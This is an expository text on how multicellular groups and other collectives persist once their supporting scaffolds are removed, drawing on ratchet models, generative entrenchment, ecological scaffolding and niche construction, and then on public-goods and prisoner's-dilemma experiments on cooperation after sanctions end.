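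Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modeled a cell population in two environments, one that favors cells in groups and one that favors cells living alone. A cell has a fitness of 1 in the environment that suits it and 1 − c in the other. The population grows from 100 cells to 100,000, and 100 cells picked at random start the next round. About one division in a thousand produces a beneficial mutation, and at any division a group cell may become a single cell or the reverse.

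A mutation of size s raises a group cell's fitness by s in the environment that favors groups and by s/5 in the other. If the mutation is a ratchet, any of the cell's descendants that live as single cells also lose s in fitness, in both environments. The average value of s is about 0.03.

Suppose c is 0.1, every mutation has size 0.03, and the population moves to the environment that favors single cells after accumulating a few ratchets. The last column below ignores chance, switching and further mutations.

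| Ratchets collected | Fitness of a group cell | Fitness of a cell that leaves | Rounds for leavers to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.00 | About 13 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.97 | About 20 |
| 2 | 0.912 | 0.94 | About 44 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.91 | Never |

Each ratcheting mutation narrows the fitness gap between single cells and the group by 0.036, mostly by harming cells that leave. With three ordinary beneficial mutations, single cells would still be well ahead, with a fitness of 1.00 against 0.918 for the group. The starting gap is about the fitness that yeast clusters lost in well-mixed liquid. Mat-forming bacteria were about 20% less fit where they did not need to reach the surface, and closing a gap of that size would take six ratcheting mutations.

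Libby and colleagues simulated populations that spent different lengths of time in the group-favoring environment, then moved them and measured how long single cells took to make up 99% of the population. With ratchets, populations that had stayed longer took longer to revert, whereas without ratchets the length of stay made little difference. When c was 0.5 instead of 0.1, however, ratchets had no visible effect over the simulated periods, because the gap was too large to narrow much.

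The model's assumptions favor ratchets because every beneficial mutation in a ratcheting run harms leavers as much as it helps the group. If only one in ten had this effect, closing the gap in the example would take about a dozen mutations instead of three. Libby and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can establish how common ratchets are.

### Delay or prevention?

Bourrat disagrees with NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve*, which describes ratchets as "ultimately preventing a reversion to a single-celled state". He points out that when the environment changes in this model, the population eventually becomes single-celled under both kinds of ratcheting, so the model shows no irreversible transition within the parameters used. In his own simulation, by contrast, slow growth seemed able to last indefinitely under some settings.

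His description fits the main simulations but not the extreme case that Libby and colleagues also report. In that case, ratchets accumulated until leavers were less fit than group cells even in the environment that favors single cells (last row of the table). In some of these runs, group cells were still present when the simulation ended after 300 rounds, about 3,000 cell generations. Libby and colleagues consider this case plausible in nature because cells in complex organisms often depend on one another so heavily that none could survive alone.

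A 300-round run cannot show that a trait will last forever, and a cell that leaves the group could still make up its disadvantage, because single cells in the model also gain beneficial mutations. After three ratchets the disadvantage is only 0.008, which an average beneficial mutation would more than cover. After ten it is 0.26, and only about one beneficial mutation in 9,000 is that large. This barrier is like the fitness valley in the model of coordinated cells, except that each new ratchet makes it deeper.

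### Closing the way out

Group life also becomes more stable if cells rarely turn into single cells. Libby and colleagues call this type 2 ratcheting, as opposed to type 1 ratcheting, which harms cells that leave the group. In an environment that favors groups, offspring that become single cells do badly, so lineages that produce fewer of them grow faster. In the simulations, the chance of switching fell from 10% per division to about 0.1%, below which further reductions brought little benefit. At that rate, a population that divides 100,000 times per round still produces about a hundred new single cells, so a reduction of this size postpones reversion. Losing a gene that cells need to live alone would be a much stronger barrier.

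Type 1 ratchets, which make single cells less fit, can create selection for type 2 ratchets, which make cells switch less often between living alone and living in groups. If the environment alternates every 10 generations between favoring single cells and favoring group cells, and each kind has a 10% advantage in its own phase, the fastest-growing lineage switches at about 20% of divisions. If type 1 ratchets then reduce the advantage of single cells to 7%, the fastest-growing lineage switches at fewer than one in a million divisions.

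The effect in the other direction is weaker. Rare switching gives group cells more divisions in which useful mutations can arise, and Libby and colleagues calculate that this could raise the chance that a single mutation closes a gap of 0.5 by a factor of 2.4. But only about one in 40 million beneficial mutations is that large in the model, so the chance remains tiny.

Some life cycles require cells to be able to leave the collective. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* feeds as separate amoebae and gathers into a multicellular slug when food runs out. The slug's spores must become amoebae again to use new food, so a ratchet that made either form hard to leave would harm the species. The same is true of the mat-forming bacteria in the imposed life cycle.

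### Features that others depend on

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt offers a more general reason why old features persist. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, define the generative entrenchment of a feature as how much of the rest of the system depends on it. Army ant colonies, for example, alternate between staying in one place and wandering. Growing larvae and newly emerged workers agitate the adults and so help to set off the wandering phase. A mutation that changed how adults respond to larvae could disrupt the whole cycle. The argument has five steps:

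1. Organisms and colonies develop through elements that produce or trigger other elements.
2. Some elements have many others depending on them, and some have few.
3. A change to an element with many dependents is more likely to break something and less likely to be an improvement.
4. Selection therefore removes changes to such elements more often, and they evolve more slowly.
5. Evolution tends to build new features on old ones, so old elements collect dependents and become harder to change.

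The third step matters most. In the simplest models, the chance that a change to a trait is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of features that depend on that trait. If a change has a 90% chance of leaving each dependent feature intact, it has a 35% chance of leaving all of them intact when there are 10, and a 0.5% chance when there are 50.

Simulations of gene networks support the fourth step. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman simulated populations of 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. A network's fitness was higher the more closely it matched an ideal wiring diagram, and every connection counted equally. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the correct connections, and Kauffman concluded that selection could not preserve a specific wiring diagram in a large network.

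*Generative Entrenchment and Evolution* (Schank and Wimsatt, 1987) extended this work by making the loss of a connection more harmful when more of the network lay downstream of it. Wimsatt and Schank later reported that about half of the correct connections still disappeared, but nearly all of the lost ones had few dependents. Even small differences in the strength of selection were enough to protect the more important connections.

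However, selection for the ideal wiring never stopped in these simulations, so they show only which parts survive mutation while the whole is still useful, not what happens after a scaffold is removed. After removal, the features that depend on an old element may no longer matter, and then changing that element does no harm. If a group's glue supports a dozen traits that help only in settling, then once selection for settling stops, the glue is no more protected than if it supported none. Entrenchment can preserve a collective trait after removal only if some of the features that depend on it are useful in the new conditions.

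Features that many others depend on can still change. Amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins have all evolved large changes in early development, even though later stages build on it. Vertebrate embryos resemble each other much more at an intermediate stage than at earlier or later ones, a pattern known as the developmental hourglass.

Wimsatt and Schank respond that their models leave out duplicate parts, backups and separate modules, all of which reduce dependence. They suspect that early stages are entrenched within each lineage, since experiments that disturb them cause problems, but that related lineages have found different routes to nearly the same intermediate stage. This is plausible, but it weakens the thesis. If biologists conclude that any old feature that changed was never entrenched, no observation could count against the argument. To test it, they would have to measure dependence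 first, by disabling the feature, and then check how much it has changed among related species.

The exceptions also suggest that entrenchment protects a feature's function better than its mechanism. A group could replace the material that binds its cells and still be a group. An experimenter who tracked only the original material would record a loss, even though the organization built on it had survived.

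### Escaping a trade-off

Groups may also last because they can do things that single cells cannot. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue that groups often begin with the trade-offs of their single-celled ancestors and later escape them. They define a trade-off as a constraint that keeps an organism from performing two functions well at once.

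Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, provide their clearest example. Many also fix nitrogen, converting nitrogen gas into ammonia, but the enzyme that does this is sensitive to the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. Single-celled species avoid the problem by photosynthesizing during the day and fixing nitrogen at night. *Trichodesmium*, which grows as a filament of similar-looking cells, does both at the same time in different cells. *Anabaena* has specialized cells that fix nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds their neighbors make, and it performs both functions better.

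Two lines in the *Pseudomonas* experiment with the imposed life cycle also seem to have avoided a trade-off, since their mats came to persist better without the usual loss of cells. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the switch that depended on damaged *mutS*.

Their model has two traits, survival and growth. At first, any gain in one causes an equal loss in the other. They then relax this rule so that mutations usually push the traits in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.9, and about 7% of mutations improve both. Evolution quickly moves the group to the best compromise available under the old constraint, then slows because further improvement depends on the rare mutations that benefit both traits.

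A cell that leaves such a group loses a combination of abilities that it cannot have alone. Bourrat and colleagues argue that this makes groups more likely to persist, and they interpret type 1 ratchets as one way of breaking a trade-off. But breaking a trade-off does not always harm a cell that leaves. In their version of the ratchet model, once the trade-off started to break, the lineage became fitter even in an environment that permanently favored single cells.

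The protection also lasts only while both abilities are useful. Where water already contains plenty of usable nitrogen, a filament gains little from fixing more while photosynthesizing. A stronger reason for caution is that a broken trade-off can depend on the scaffold as much as slow growth does. Bourrat and colleagues count the sterile cells in the patch model as a broken trade-off because the cells helped a group disperse without slowing its growth as much. But this benefit depended entirely on patches that kept the groups apart. If the walls were opened, the sterile cells would also help the fast growers that moved in.

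Bourrat and colleagues propose broken trade-offs as a sign that a transition is under way. They add that trade-offs also break in evolution unrelated to group formation, as when animals evolve new body plans. None of their cases involves removing the conditions that favored the group, so the evidence that broken trade-offs stabilize groups remains indirect.

### Dependence without benefit

Members can also come to depend on a group by accident. Molecular biologists proposed this process, called constructive neutral evolution, to explain why some cellular machinery, such as the apparatus that edits RNA, seems more elaborate than its job requires.

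Cells can come to depend on a group even if no step toward dependence makes any cell or group fitter. Suppose every cell in a cluster makes a vitamin and leaks a little of it. A cell that loses the vitamin gene can live on what its neighbors leak, so the mutation does it no harm and may become common by chance. Other cells may lose other genes in the same way, until no cell can grow alone. A cell that has lost several genes would have to repair all of them to live outside the group again. Dependence accumulates because there are usually more ways to break a gene than to restore it.

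Unlike in a type 1 ratchet, the mutations in this process give no advantage inside the group. If making the vitamin used resources, cells without the gene would grow faster, and selection would spread the loss as it does in such a ratchet.

Neutral dependence builds up slowly. On average, harmless mutations spread through a whole population at about the same rate as they arise in a single line of descent. If 20 genes were essential only for solitary life, and each broke once in a million divisions, one would be lost about every 50,000 generations, which is longer than any experiment described so far. Over millions of years, the same process could remove dozens of such genes. This may partly explain why laboratory clusters revert easily and ancient organisms do not.

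Losses that are neutral within a group accumulate only if cells rarely live alone. A slime mold amoeba that lost an ability it needed for feeding would die in its next single-celled phase, so selection would preserve the ability. Selection would also preserve the abilities members need to live alone if a scaffold releases them from time to time.

### Bees that returned to solitary life

Social insects provide the best-known examples of collective organization that has been lost and of organization that seems permanent. In the simplest societies, a queen lays most of the eggs while some of her daughters stay in the nest as workers. Several lineages of sweat bees had social ancestors but now live alone. Some species raise workers where the summer is long enough for two broods and nest alone where it is short. Workers in these species closely resemble their mother, and many can still mate and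 lay eggs, so the bees lose little they need when they return to solitary life.

No known ant or honeybee lineage has gone back to an independent solitary life. A honeybee queen cannot collect pollen or build comb, and she starts a new colony only with a swarm of workers. Some entomologists say a lineage passes a point of no return when queens and workers become physically different and committed to their roles for life. Ratchets, entrenchment and neutral losses could all help prevent a return to solitary life, since each caste can lose abilities that the other supplies.

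Researchers still dispute whether there is a single point of no return. Queens of many ant species found colonies alone and raise the first workers themselves, so having distinct castes does not always remove the skills of solitary life. Some ants have lost the queen caste, and mated workers lay the eggs instead. Others have lost the worker caste but still depend on workers of other ant species, living as parasites in their colonies.

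The absence of known returns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few lineages have evolved such castes independently. If there were 10, each with a one-in-four chance of returning to solitary life over its history, there would still be about a 6% chance that none had done so. Closely related species can't simply be counted as separate cases, since they inherited their castes from the same ancestor. Solitary species may also already live where a returning ant would have to, which would keep it from succeeding even if it had every ability it needed.

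### Telling a barrier from slow loss

A long follow-up does not always show whether groups persist because of a barrier to losing them or because of inertia. In the ratchet simulations, some populations kept their groups three to five times as long as the median population under the same conditions, so one long-lived population is weak evidence of a barrier.

A better test is to remove the scaffold and compete the group against cells that have left it. These cells should come from the evolved group, not from the single-celled ancestor used in the yeast competitions. Mutants of the evolved strain that can no longer form groups could stand in for them, as could evolved cells kept apart by shaking the culture. Bourrat and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how well such stand-ins work.

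Libby and colleagues suggest identifying ratchets by having cells with a trait compete against cells without it, once in groups and once alone. A type 1 ratchet would help cells in groups but harm them alone. A neutral dependence would make no difference in groups but harm cells alone, and an ordinary useful mutation would help in both settings.

Comparing populations of different sizes can also help show why a collective trait persists. If it persists because single-celled mutants are rare, a population ten times as large should produce one sooner and lose the trait earlier. If it persists because cells that leave the group usually do worse than those that stay, having ten times as many leave shouldn't speed up the loss, unless the population is big enough to produce a cell with several repairs at once.

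Even if cells die after leaving a group, researchers have to test them in more than one environment to learn whether they can live alone. Yeast cells digest sucrose (table sugar) outside the cell, and much of the product drifts away. At low density, clusters can grow on sucrose because cells take up sugar lost by their neighbors, but solitary cells cannot. This looks like a complete barrier to living alone, but it should disappear on glucose, which a cell can take up directly.

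## Does the support have to disappear, or can the collective maintain it?

Some collectives can last for millions of years without ever losing their support. Many bacteria live only inside animals, and ants live in nests that earlier ants dug. The bacteria depend on hosts they did not make, while the ants can dig again if a nest collapses. A collective that maintains its own support can survive some kinds of removal, depending mostly on how fast it rebuilds.

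### Temporary and permanent scaffolds

The word "scaffold" comes from building sites, where workers take the scaffolding down once the job is done. In *Scaffold*, Neto and Meynell (2023) try to give it a precise meaning in evolutionary biology, since a skeptic might think it is only a colorful synonym for "cause". They define a scaffold as a structure outside a system that gradually redirects it from its default outcome, the one it would ordinarily move toward, to a different and otherwise unlikely one. Something that merely sets off a change does not qualify. A scaffold also has several parts that work only in the right combination, such as the amount of food, the separation of the patches and the timing of dispersal in the patch model. Neto and Meynell expect the system to move back toward its default without the scaffold, even after it has reached the new outcome, unless it has endogenized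 what it gained.

Nothing in this definition requires the scaffold to go away. Both temporary and permanent scaffolds fit it, in the development of one organism as well as in evolution:

| | Temporary scaffold | Permanent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Development | An adult who helps a child cross the street | A pole that holds up a climbing bean |
| Evolution | Small patches of food in which cells evolve coordination | The animal body around bacteria that can live nowhere else |

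In Neto and Meynell's example, a child who crosses the road with an adult many times learns to read the signs and watch the traffic, and can then cross alone. If the adult stops helping too early, the child may fail to learn. The simulated cells described earlier behaved similarly, since they kept their coordination in large patches only if they had spent long enough in small ones. The bean never grows a stem stiff enough to stand without the pole, so removing the pole doesn't show whether the support has lasted long enough.

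Bourrat and colleagues suggest bacteria that infect hosts as a natural case of ecological scaffolding. Each host is a patch of resources that keeps one group apart from the others, and a group reproduces by infecting a new host, often with very few cells. They would not be surprised if some of these groups divided reproductive labor among their members, as a body does. In lichens, the support is another organism. A lichen consists of a fungus and a photosynthetic partner, and neither can live alone where lichens grow. Either partner can be seen as the other's scaffold.

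Bourrat and colleagues also describe a scaffold as transient. They say it disappears as a result of endogenization, and that this is why living examples are hard to find. The bacteria they discuss do not fit this description well. A microbe that never leaves its host gains nothing from being able to live without one, so selection does not favor that ability. The longer the host remains, the more of the microbe's other features may come to depend on it, which is generative entrenchment applied to a structure outside the group.

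A lineage can also need a scaffold permanently even if each member needs it only for a time. One child outgrows an adult's help, but the next child needs it again. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, mentions evidence that bacteria which infants pick up from their mothers at birth matter for the development of the immune system. If they matter only in infancy, removing them from an adult would do little, but removing them from a whole population would harm every later generation. A removal test on a collective is ambiguous in the same way, because a group that no longer needs its support may still have offspring that do.

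### Clarke and Bourrat on external mechanisms

Clarke and Bourrat disagree about whether a lasting external support can be enough to make a group an individual. Clarke's argument in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013) starts from biologists' need to know what to count. Female aphids clone themselves all summer, so a biologist could count every insect or treat the whole clone as one large individual. Suppose every insect in a clone carries the same version of a gene in spring, but by the end of summer a fitter version has spread to 80% of them. A biologist who counts only clones will wrongly expect next year's clones to carry mostly the old version. For Clarke, individuals are the units that biologists have to count to get such predictions right.

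She identifies individuals by what their mechanisms do. Policing mechanisms limit natural selection among the parts of a unit. Starting from a single cell does this by making the parts nearly identical, and worker bees do it by eating eggs that other workers lay. Demarcation mechanisms increase or preserve selection between whole units. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, for example, spread over rocks until they touch, and then either join their blood vessels or form a barrier of scar tissue. An individual must have both policing and demarcation. A muscle cell has plenty of policing but cannot take part in selection in its own right, so it is not an individual.

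Because these definitions refer only to effects, they easily admit external mechanisms. If a wall in the environment is as good as a skin at limiting selection within groups and preserving selection between them, it seems to deserve the same status. Clarke does not go quite that far, and would also require the mechanism to be stable enough for its effect to be heritable.

Bourrat accepts that external mechanisms can start a transition but denies that they can complete one, for two reasons. They may fail to distinguish an individual from a herd, such as deer gathered on patches of grass, and even a small change in the surroundings could dissolve a group that depends on them.

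The herd argument is the weaker of the two. Bourrat concedes in a note that his herds lack any policing mechanism, so Clarke's definition strictly excludes them. He adds that the environment could supply policing as well, for instance by letting only one founder into each patch. Clarke's later paper contains what amounts to a reply. She proposes to measure how far groups are individuals by the share of all selection that acts between them:

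share = selection between groups / (selection within groups + selection between groups)

If selection between groups changes a trait by 6% and selection within them changes it by 2% in the opposite direction, the between-group share of selection is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. Clarke then imagines a biologist who sorts giraffes on paper into a tall group and a short group. Height does not vary within either group, so the share is 1, the highest possible, although the groups do not exist in nature. Clarke proposes counting selection between groups only where some mechanism ties the members' fates together. For example, if predators chose herds by average height, a hormone that kept tall giraffes close to short ones would tie their fates together.

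The deer fail the same test. If each deer escapes predators by its own speed, the herd doesn't affect its chances of escape, whether grass or a hormone holds the herd together. The example shows that a boundary is not enough to make a group an individual, but not where the boundary must come from.

The argument from exposure to change is harder to answer, and it depends on what "stable enough" requires. Bourrat doubts that an external mechanism could be stable unless some internal property of the group controlled it, which would make the mechanism partly internal. This seems too strong, since tides refill rock pools every day whatever the cells in them do. Whether a structure is stable enough depends on how long it lasts compared with the time that selection between groups needs.

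A trait that gives mats on reeds a 5% advantage per mat generation would take about 190 generations to spread from 1% of the mats to 99%. If a generation lasts a week, the reeds have to be there for more than three and a half years. A pond that dries out every summer would not last long enough, though it might for a trait with a much larger advantage. Offspring must also grow on much the same structure as their parents did. If new mats landed on surfaces of every kind, a parent's success on a reed would predict little about its offspring's success.

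Clarke's 2016 paper brings her closer to Bourrat. She writes that individuality ought to be intrinsic to the unit, and she objects to defining it by current selection, which depends on the environment and on luck. She wants a definition that supports predictions, and biologists can predict how mats on reeds will evolve only as far as they can predict the reeds. By this standard, a very reliable external wall could still be enough for the group inside it to count as an individual, while Bourrat would call that group Darwinian-like as long as the wall stood. The practical argument for his view is that a group keeps its internal mechanisms when it moves to another pond.

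Bourrat does not require complete independence, however. He concludes that resilience to every possible disturbance would be too strict a standard, since even animals can lose control of their cells, as in cancer. Clarke also treats individuality as a matter of degree.

### Structures that groups build

In niche construction, organisms change their environment and so alter the selection that acts on them and their descendants. Biologists call the altered environment that one generation leaves to the next an ecological inheritance. *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page on a website about the theory, gives the example of earthworms, which live in soil that their ancestors' activity produced, and describes niche construction as a process that evolutionary explanations have traditionally neglected.

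Ecological inheritance differs from genetic inheritance in who receives it and how it lasts. A worm's genes go only to its offspring, but the soil it has worked benefits any worm that lives there, related or not. That soil can also outlast the worm without being copied, whereas a burrow may collapse within days unless its occupants repair it.

A structure of this kind falls between Clarke's external mechanisms and Bourrat's internal ones, since it lies outside every member of the group but exists because of what the members do. Bourrat works through an imagined case in which dead cells or waste build up around a patch of food:

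1. The barrier limits the growth of the cells inside and keeps out cells from other patches.
2. At first this harms the cells inside, because it eventually condemns them.
3. The barrier also separates the population into groups, so selection begins to act as it does in the patch model, although no reed or rock pool imposed the separation.
4. Mutations that help cells disperse over longer intervals, or that police the group, can now spread. They would have had no such opportunity among free-living cells.
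5. The barrier may eventually become part of the collective, as shells have in molluscs. In some cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, evolution has moved the shell inside the body.

Waste has an advantage over glue as a starting material. Cheats spread in the bacterial mats because a cell that stops making glue saves resources. A cell saves little by not producing waste, and it cannot avoid dying, so a barrier of by-products could build up before the problem of cheats is solved, even though it harms the cells that make it. Bourrat and colleagues point to a controversial hypothesis that shells began similarly, as a by-product of getting rid of excess calcium, and only later protected animals from predators.

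This remains a thought experiment. Bourrat's published simulation has no barrier of this kind, and in 2024 he and his colleagues still left formal models of it to future work. The fourth step most needs testing, because a barrier that dooms the cells inside might kill them before any useful mutation appears.

### A wall and its builders

Models of scaffolding usually treat the scaffold as a fixed condition. *Modeling Scaffolded Development into the Adjacent Possible Environment* proposes instead to model scaffolds as changing systems, in the same way as the organisms that they support. The simplest version needs two variables. Let C be the share of cells that help build a wall around their patch, and W the height of the wall, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With primes marking the next generation, and with invented numbers, the rules are

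W′ = 0.9W + 0.1C

C′/(1 − C′) = (0.9 + 0.2W) × C/(1 − C)

The wall loses a tenth of its height each generation, and the builders replace some or all of the loss. Building uses up resources, so with no wall the builders leave 0.9 times as many descendants as other cells. A complete wall keeps groups apart, which lets groups with many builders outcompete the rest, and the builders leave 1.1 times as many descendants as other cells on average. When the wall is at half height, builders and other cells leave equal numbers of descendants.

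Each variable strengthens the other. More builders make a higher wall, and a higher wall makes building more worthwhile. The population therefore has two stable states, one in which every cell builds and the wall is complete, and another with neither builders nor wall. Starting from different conditions gives these results:

| Starting point and intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5% builders, no wall | The builders die out |
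| 5% builders inside a complete natural wall, which vanishes after 30 generations | The builders have reached 48% and their own wall 29% of full height; both then disappear |
| The same, but the natural wall vanishes after 40 generations | The builders have reached 70% and their own wall 49% of full height; both then become complete |
| 95% builders, whose wall an experimenter destroys once | The builders dip to 93%, and the wall is back above half height after 8 generations |
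| 60% builders, whose wall an experimenter destroys once | Builders and wall both disappear |
| 95% builders, with the experimenter keeping the wall at zero | The builders fall to 50% after 28 generations and to 1% after 72 |

"Removing the support" could describe five of these six cases, in three different senses. Taking away the natural wall removes the scaffold that started the process, as the earlier models of scaffolding did. Destroying the builders' own wall once is a disturbance, and recovering from it shows the resilience that Bourrat requires of an individual. Keeping the wall at zero cancels the effect of building, and no group can withstand that for long, however many builders it has. A report on such an experiment should therefore give the share of builders when the support was removed and state whether they had a chance to rebuild.

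The structure can also outlast the behavior that made it. If every cell stopped building, a wall that lost a tenth of its height each generation would halve in about seven generations. A wall made of something as durable as shell might lose only a thousandth per generation and take almost 700 to halve. Meanwhile, groups would remain separate although no member was maintaining the separation. An observer could easily mistake this environmental inertia for upkeep. To tell them apart, an experimenter could damage part of the wall and see whether the cells repair it.

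### When group structure evolves with cooperation

Even without a wall, cells cooperate more readily in small groups, because each cooperator gets back a larger share of what it contributes. Cells may also inherit a tendency to form groups of a certain size, so cooperation and group size can evolve together.

Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 offspring to make food worth 3, which everyone in its group shares equally. In a group of ten, the cooperator gets back only 0.3, so selfish cells do better. In a pair it gets back 1.5, so cooperation pays. Suppose also that cells otherwise have 10 offspring each, and that living in a group of ten adds 1 because large groups are safer. Selfish cells in groups of ten then have 11 offspring each, selfish pairs have 10 and cooperative pairs have 12. Without cooperation, living in pairs is a disadvantage, and it becomes worthwhile only when more than half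 of the paired cells cooperate.

If a population consists mostly of selfish cells in groups of ten, and a fifth of its few paired cells cooperate, the number of paired cells at first falls relative to the others, by some 60% over about 30 generations. Cooperators spread among the paired cells during this decline, and once they make up more than half, the paired cells begin to gain on the others, eventually by 9% per generation. The tendency to live in pairs spreads because the cells that inherit it usually inherit cooperation too. If the cells exchanged genes freely, this association would weaken, and the two traits would be less likely to spread together.

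An experimenter could remove the structure by forcing all the cells into groups of ten. Cooperators would then fall from 99% to half in about 85 generations, but nothing would select against the tendency to form pairs, because no cell could act on it. If the experimenter soon let the cells group freely, they would return to pairs and cooperation would recover. If she waited until no cooperators were left, the cells would form selfish pairs, and any mutant that preferred large groups would replace them. The evolved structure would protect cooperation against a short removal but not a long one, and a measurement taken during the removal would not distinguish the two.

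This kind of structure is more internal than the wall, since the genome carries the tendency to form groups and each generation re-creates them. In snowflake yeast, the structure comes from the cells themselves, because the mutation that keeps daughter cells attached also makes each cluster nearly clonal. Even there, the structure lasted only where clusters did well enough, as the lines on agar showed.

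### Inherited damage

What a group leaves to its descendants can also harm them. Theorists call this negative niche construction, and pollution is a common example. Bourrat points out that fast growers in the patch models also do this, because they use up the food their descendants will need, while slow growers leave a better patch behind.

Suppose cells that dump their waste grow by 10% more per generation than clean cells, but each generation of dumping permanently lowers the growth of every cell in the patch by 2%. If dumpers and clean cells live in separate patches, the dumpers are about 32% ahead after 5 generations. They lose their lead after 10 or 11 generations, and by generation 20 they have only a seventh as many cells as the clean group. If the two types share a patch, the waste harms both equally and the dumpers stay ahead, with almost seven times as many descendants per founder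 by generation 20. Selection therefore favors clean cells only if the groups are separate and stay in one place long enough to live with their own waste.

Effects on descendants can also help cooperation. When cells stay close to where they were born, a cell that helps its neighbors mostly helps relatives, but these relatives also compete with one another for local resources, which can cancel the benefit. Bourrat cites a 2007 model by the biologist Laurent Lehmann in which altruism evolved more easily under these conditions when its effects outlasted the actor. Leaving food for one's descendants is one example.

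Laboratory routines can unintentionally wipe out an ecological inheritance. In the yeast experiments, cells were moved into fresh food every day, or about every seven generations. In the waste example, dumpers would be about 27% ahead after seven generations and would then get a clean patch, so they would win every round. Wall builders would also lose under this routine. Even at 95% of the population, they would need about eight generations to raise the wall above half height, so they would be at a disadvantage throughout every round and would eventually disappear. The same cells would recover if an experimenter destroyed their wall only once.

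## Do people keep cooperating after sanctions are withdrawn?

People who cooperate because others can punish them usually cooperate less as soon as the punishment ends. In the best-known experiment, they behaved like people who had never faced punishment within ten rounds of its removal. Other experiments find that cooperation carries over into the next decision, but they end before participants learn what cooperating costs them. Removal tests are easier to run on people than on bacteria, because an experimenter can withdraw a fine with one announcement, but few researchers have followed the participants for long.

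### The public goods game

Economists study cooperation with the public goods game, in which each player earns more by keeping her money but everyone does better if all contribute. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens. All four decided at the same time how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who had contributed nothing.

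If all four members contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A member who keeps her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs ends with 44, and they end with 24. Contributions usually fall over repeated rounds. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the tokens and 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round.

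They then let members punish one another. After seeing each other's contributions, members could assign points, each of which took away a tenth of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. If all three contributors in the example assign the free rider one point, her income falls from 44 to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing.

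Participants paid to punish others, even people they would never meet again, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. Purely selfish people would not pay to punish, so free riders would have no reason to fear them. In groups that stayed together, members contributed an average of 17 of their 20 tokens with punishment, compared with 7.5 without it.

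### Ten rounds with punishment, then ten without

The 112 students in the main experiment played ten rounds with the punishment option and ten without it. Partners stayed in the same group throughout, while strangers joined a new random group every round. In three of the five sessions punishment came first, which makes them removal tests. The participants learned that there would be a second part only after the first had ended. The other two sessions began without punishment, so their first ten rounds show how people behave who have never had it. These averages, in tokens out of 20, combine the paper's results for each session and group:

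| Participants | Last round with punishment | Average over ten rounds without it | Last round without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, after punishment ended | 12.1 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Strangers who had not yet had punishment | | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Partners, after punishment ended | 18.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Partners who had not yet had punishment | | 7.6 | 3.0 |

Contributions fell in the first round after sanctions were withdrawn, and among the strangers they kept falling until the eighth. This decline is much faster than any in the yeast or the bacteria. Cells revert only as mutants arise and spread, whereas people can foresee that others will stop contributing and stop first.

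Fehr and Gächter attribute the pattern to a mix of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do the same. Punishment lets the cooperators discipline the selfish members. Without it, cooperators can respond to free riders only by withholding their own contributions.

The control had only one session of strangers and six groups of partners, compared with two and four in the other condition, so the comparison could easily miss a lasting effect of a token or two. When punishment ended, participants also stopped seeing what each person had given and learned only the group's total. This probably mattered little, because participants in two extra sessions without punishment saw every contribution and gave the same amounts.

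### Can a sanction leave a group worse off?

After a sanction is withdrawn, cooperation could fall below the level of people who never had one. If everyone pays because of a fine, nobody can tell who would have paid anyway. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues argue in *Undermining trust and cooperation* (2006) that sanctions therefore weaken the belief that others want to cooperate. In their experiments, participants who had experienced a sanction trusted the other members of their group less than participants who had not. The sanction also reduced cooperation in groups where trust had been high at the start.

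In two laboratory experiments by Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), cooperation fell significantly after the researchers removed a system of rewards or punishments. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the sanctions did, and the increase was more likely to last. In their analysis, sanctions affected later cooperation through people's trust that others would cooperate.

An earlier experiment, *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005), found that people who already had a sanction strongly supported it, whatever they learned about how their group was doing. They were also more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. The researchers suggest that having such a system creates the need for it. If so, the sanction would be a scaffold that weakens the cooperation it supports, and a group that lost it would appear to have needed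 it all along.

Fehr and Gächter's results give little support to the idea that losing sanctions leaves people less cooperative than if they had never had them. Strangers contributed about a token less after losing punishment than strangers who had not yet had it, but there was almost no difference among partners. The type of sanction may explain the contrast with fines from an outside authority. Participants who lost income to punishment knew that other members had paid to impose it, which suggests that some people care about cooperation. They could not learn this from an outside fine.

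### Habits from long games

Meeting the same person again can also be a scaffold. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earned 4 units each, and two defectors earned 1 each. In one condition, each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, and defecting against a cooperator earned 5. In the other, the chance was 1 in 8 and defecting against a cooperator earned 6.

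In the long games, which lasted eight rounds on average, two steady cooperators could expect 32 units each, while a player who always defected against someone who retaliated could expect 12. In the short games, the cooperators could expect about 4.6 units and the defector about 6.1, so defecting earned more. People learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

Everyone then played several one-shot games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one person divides 100 units between themselves and another person, who has no say. People from the long games gave away 22.7 units on average, and people from the short games gave 9.5. An online version with 237 Americans used recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games, and the gap was similar (27.4% versus 16.5%).

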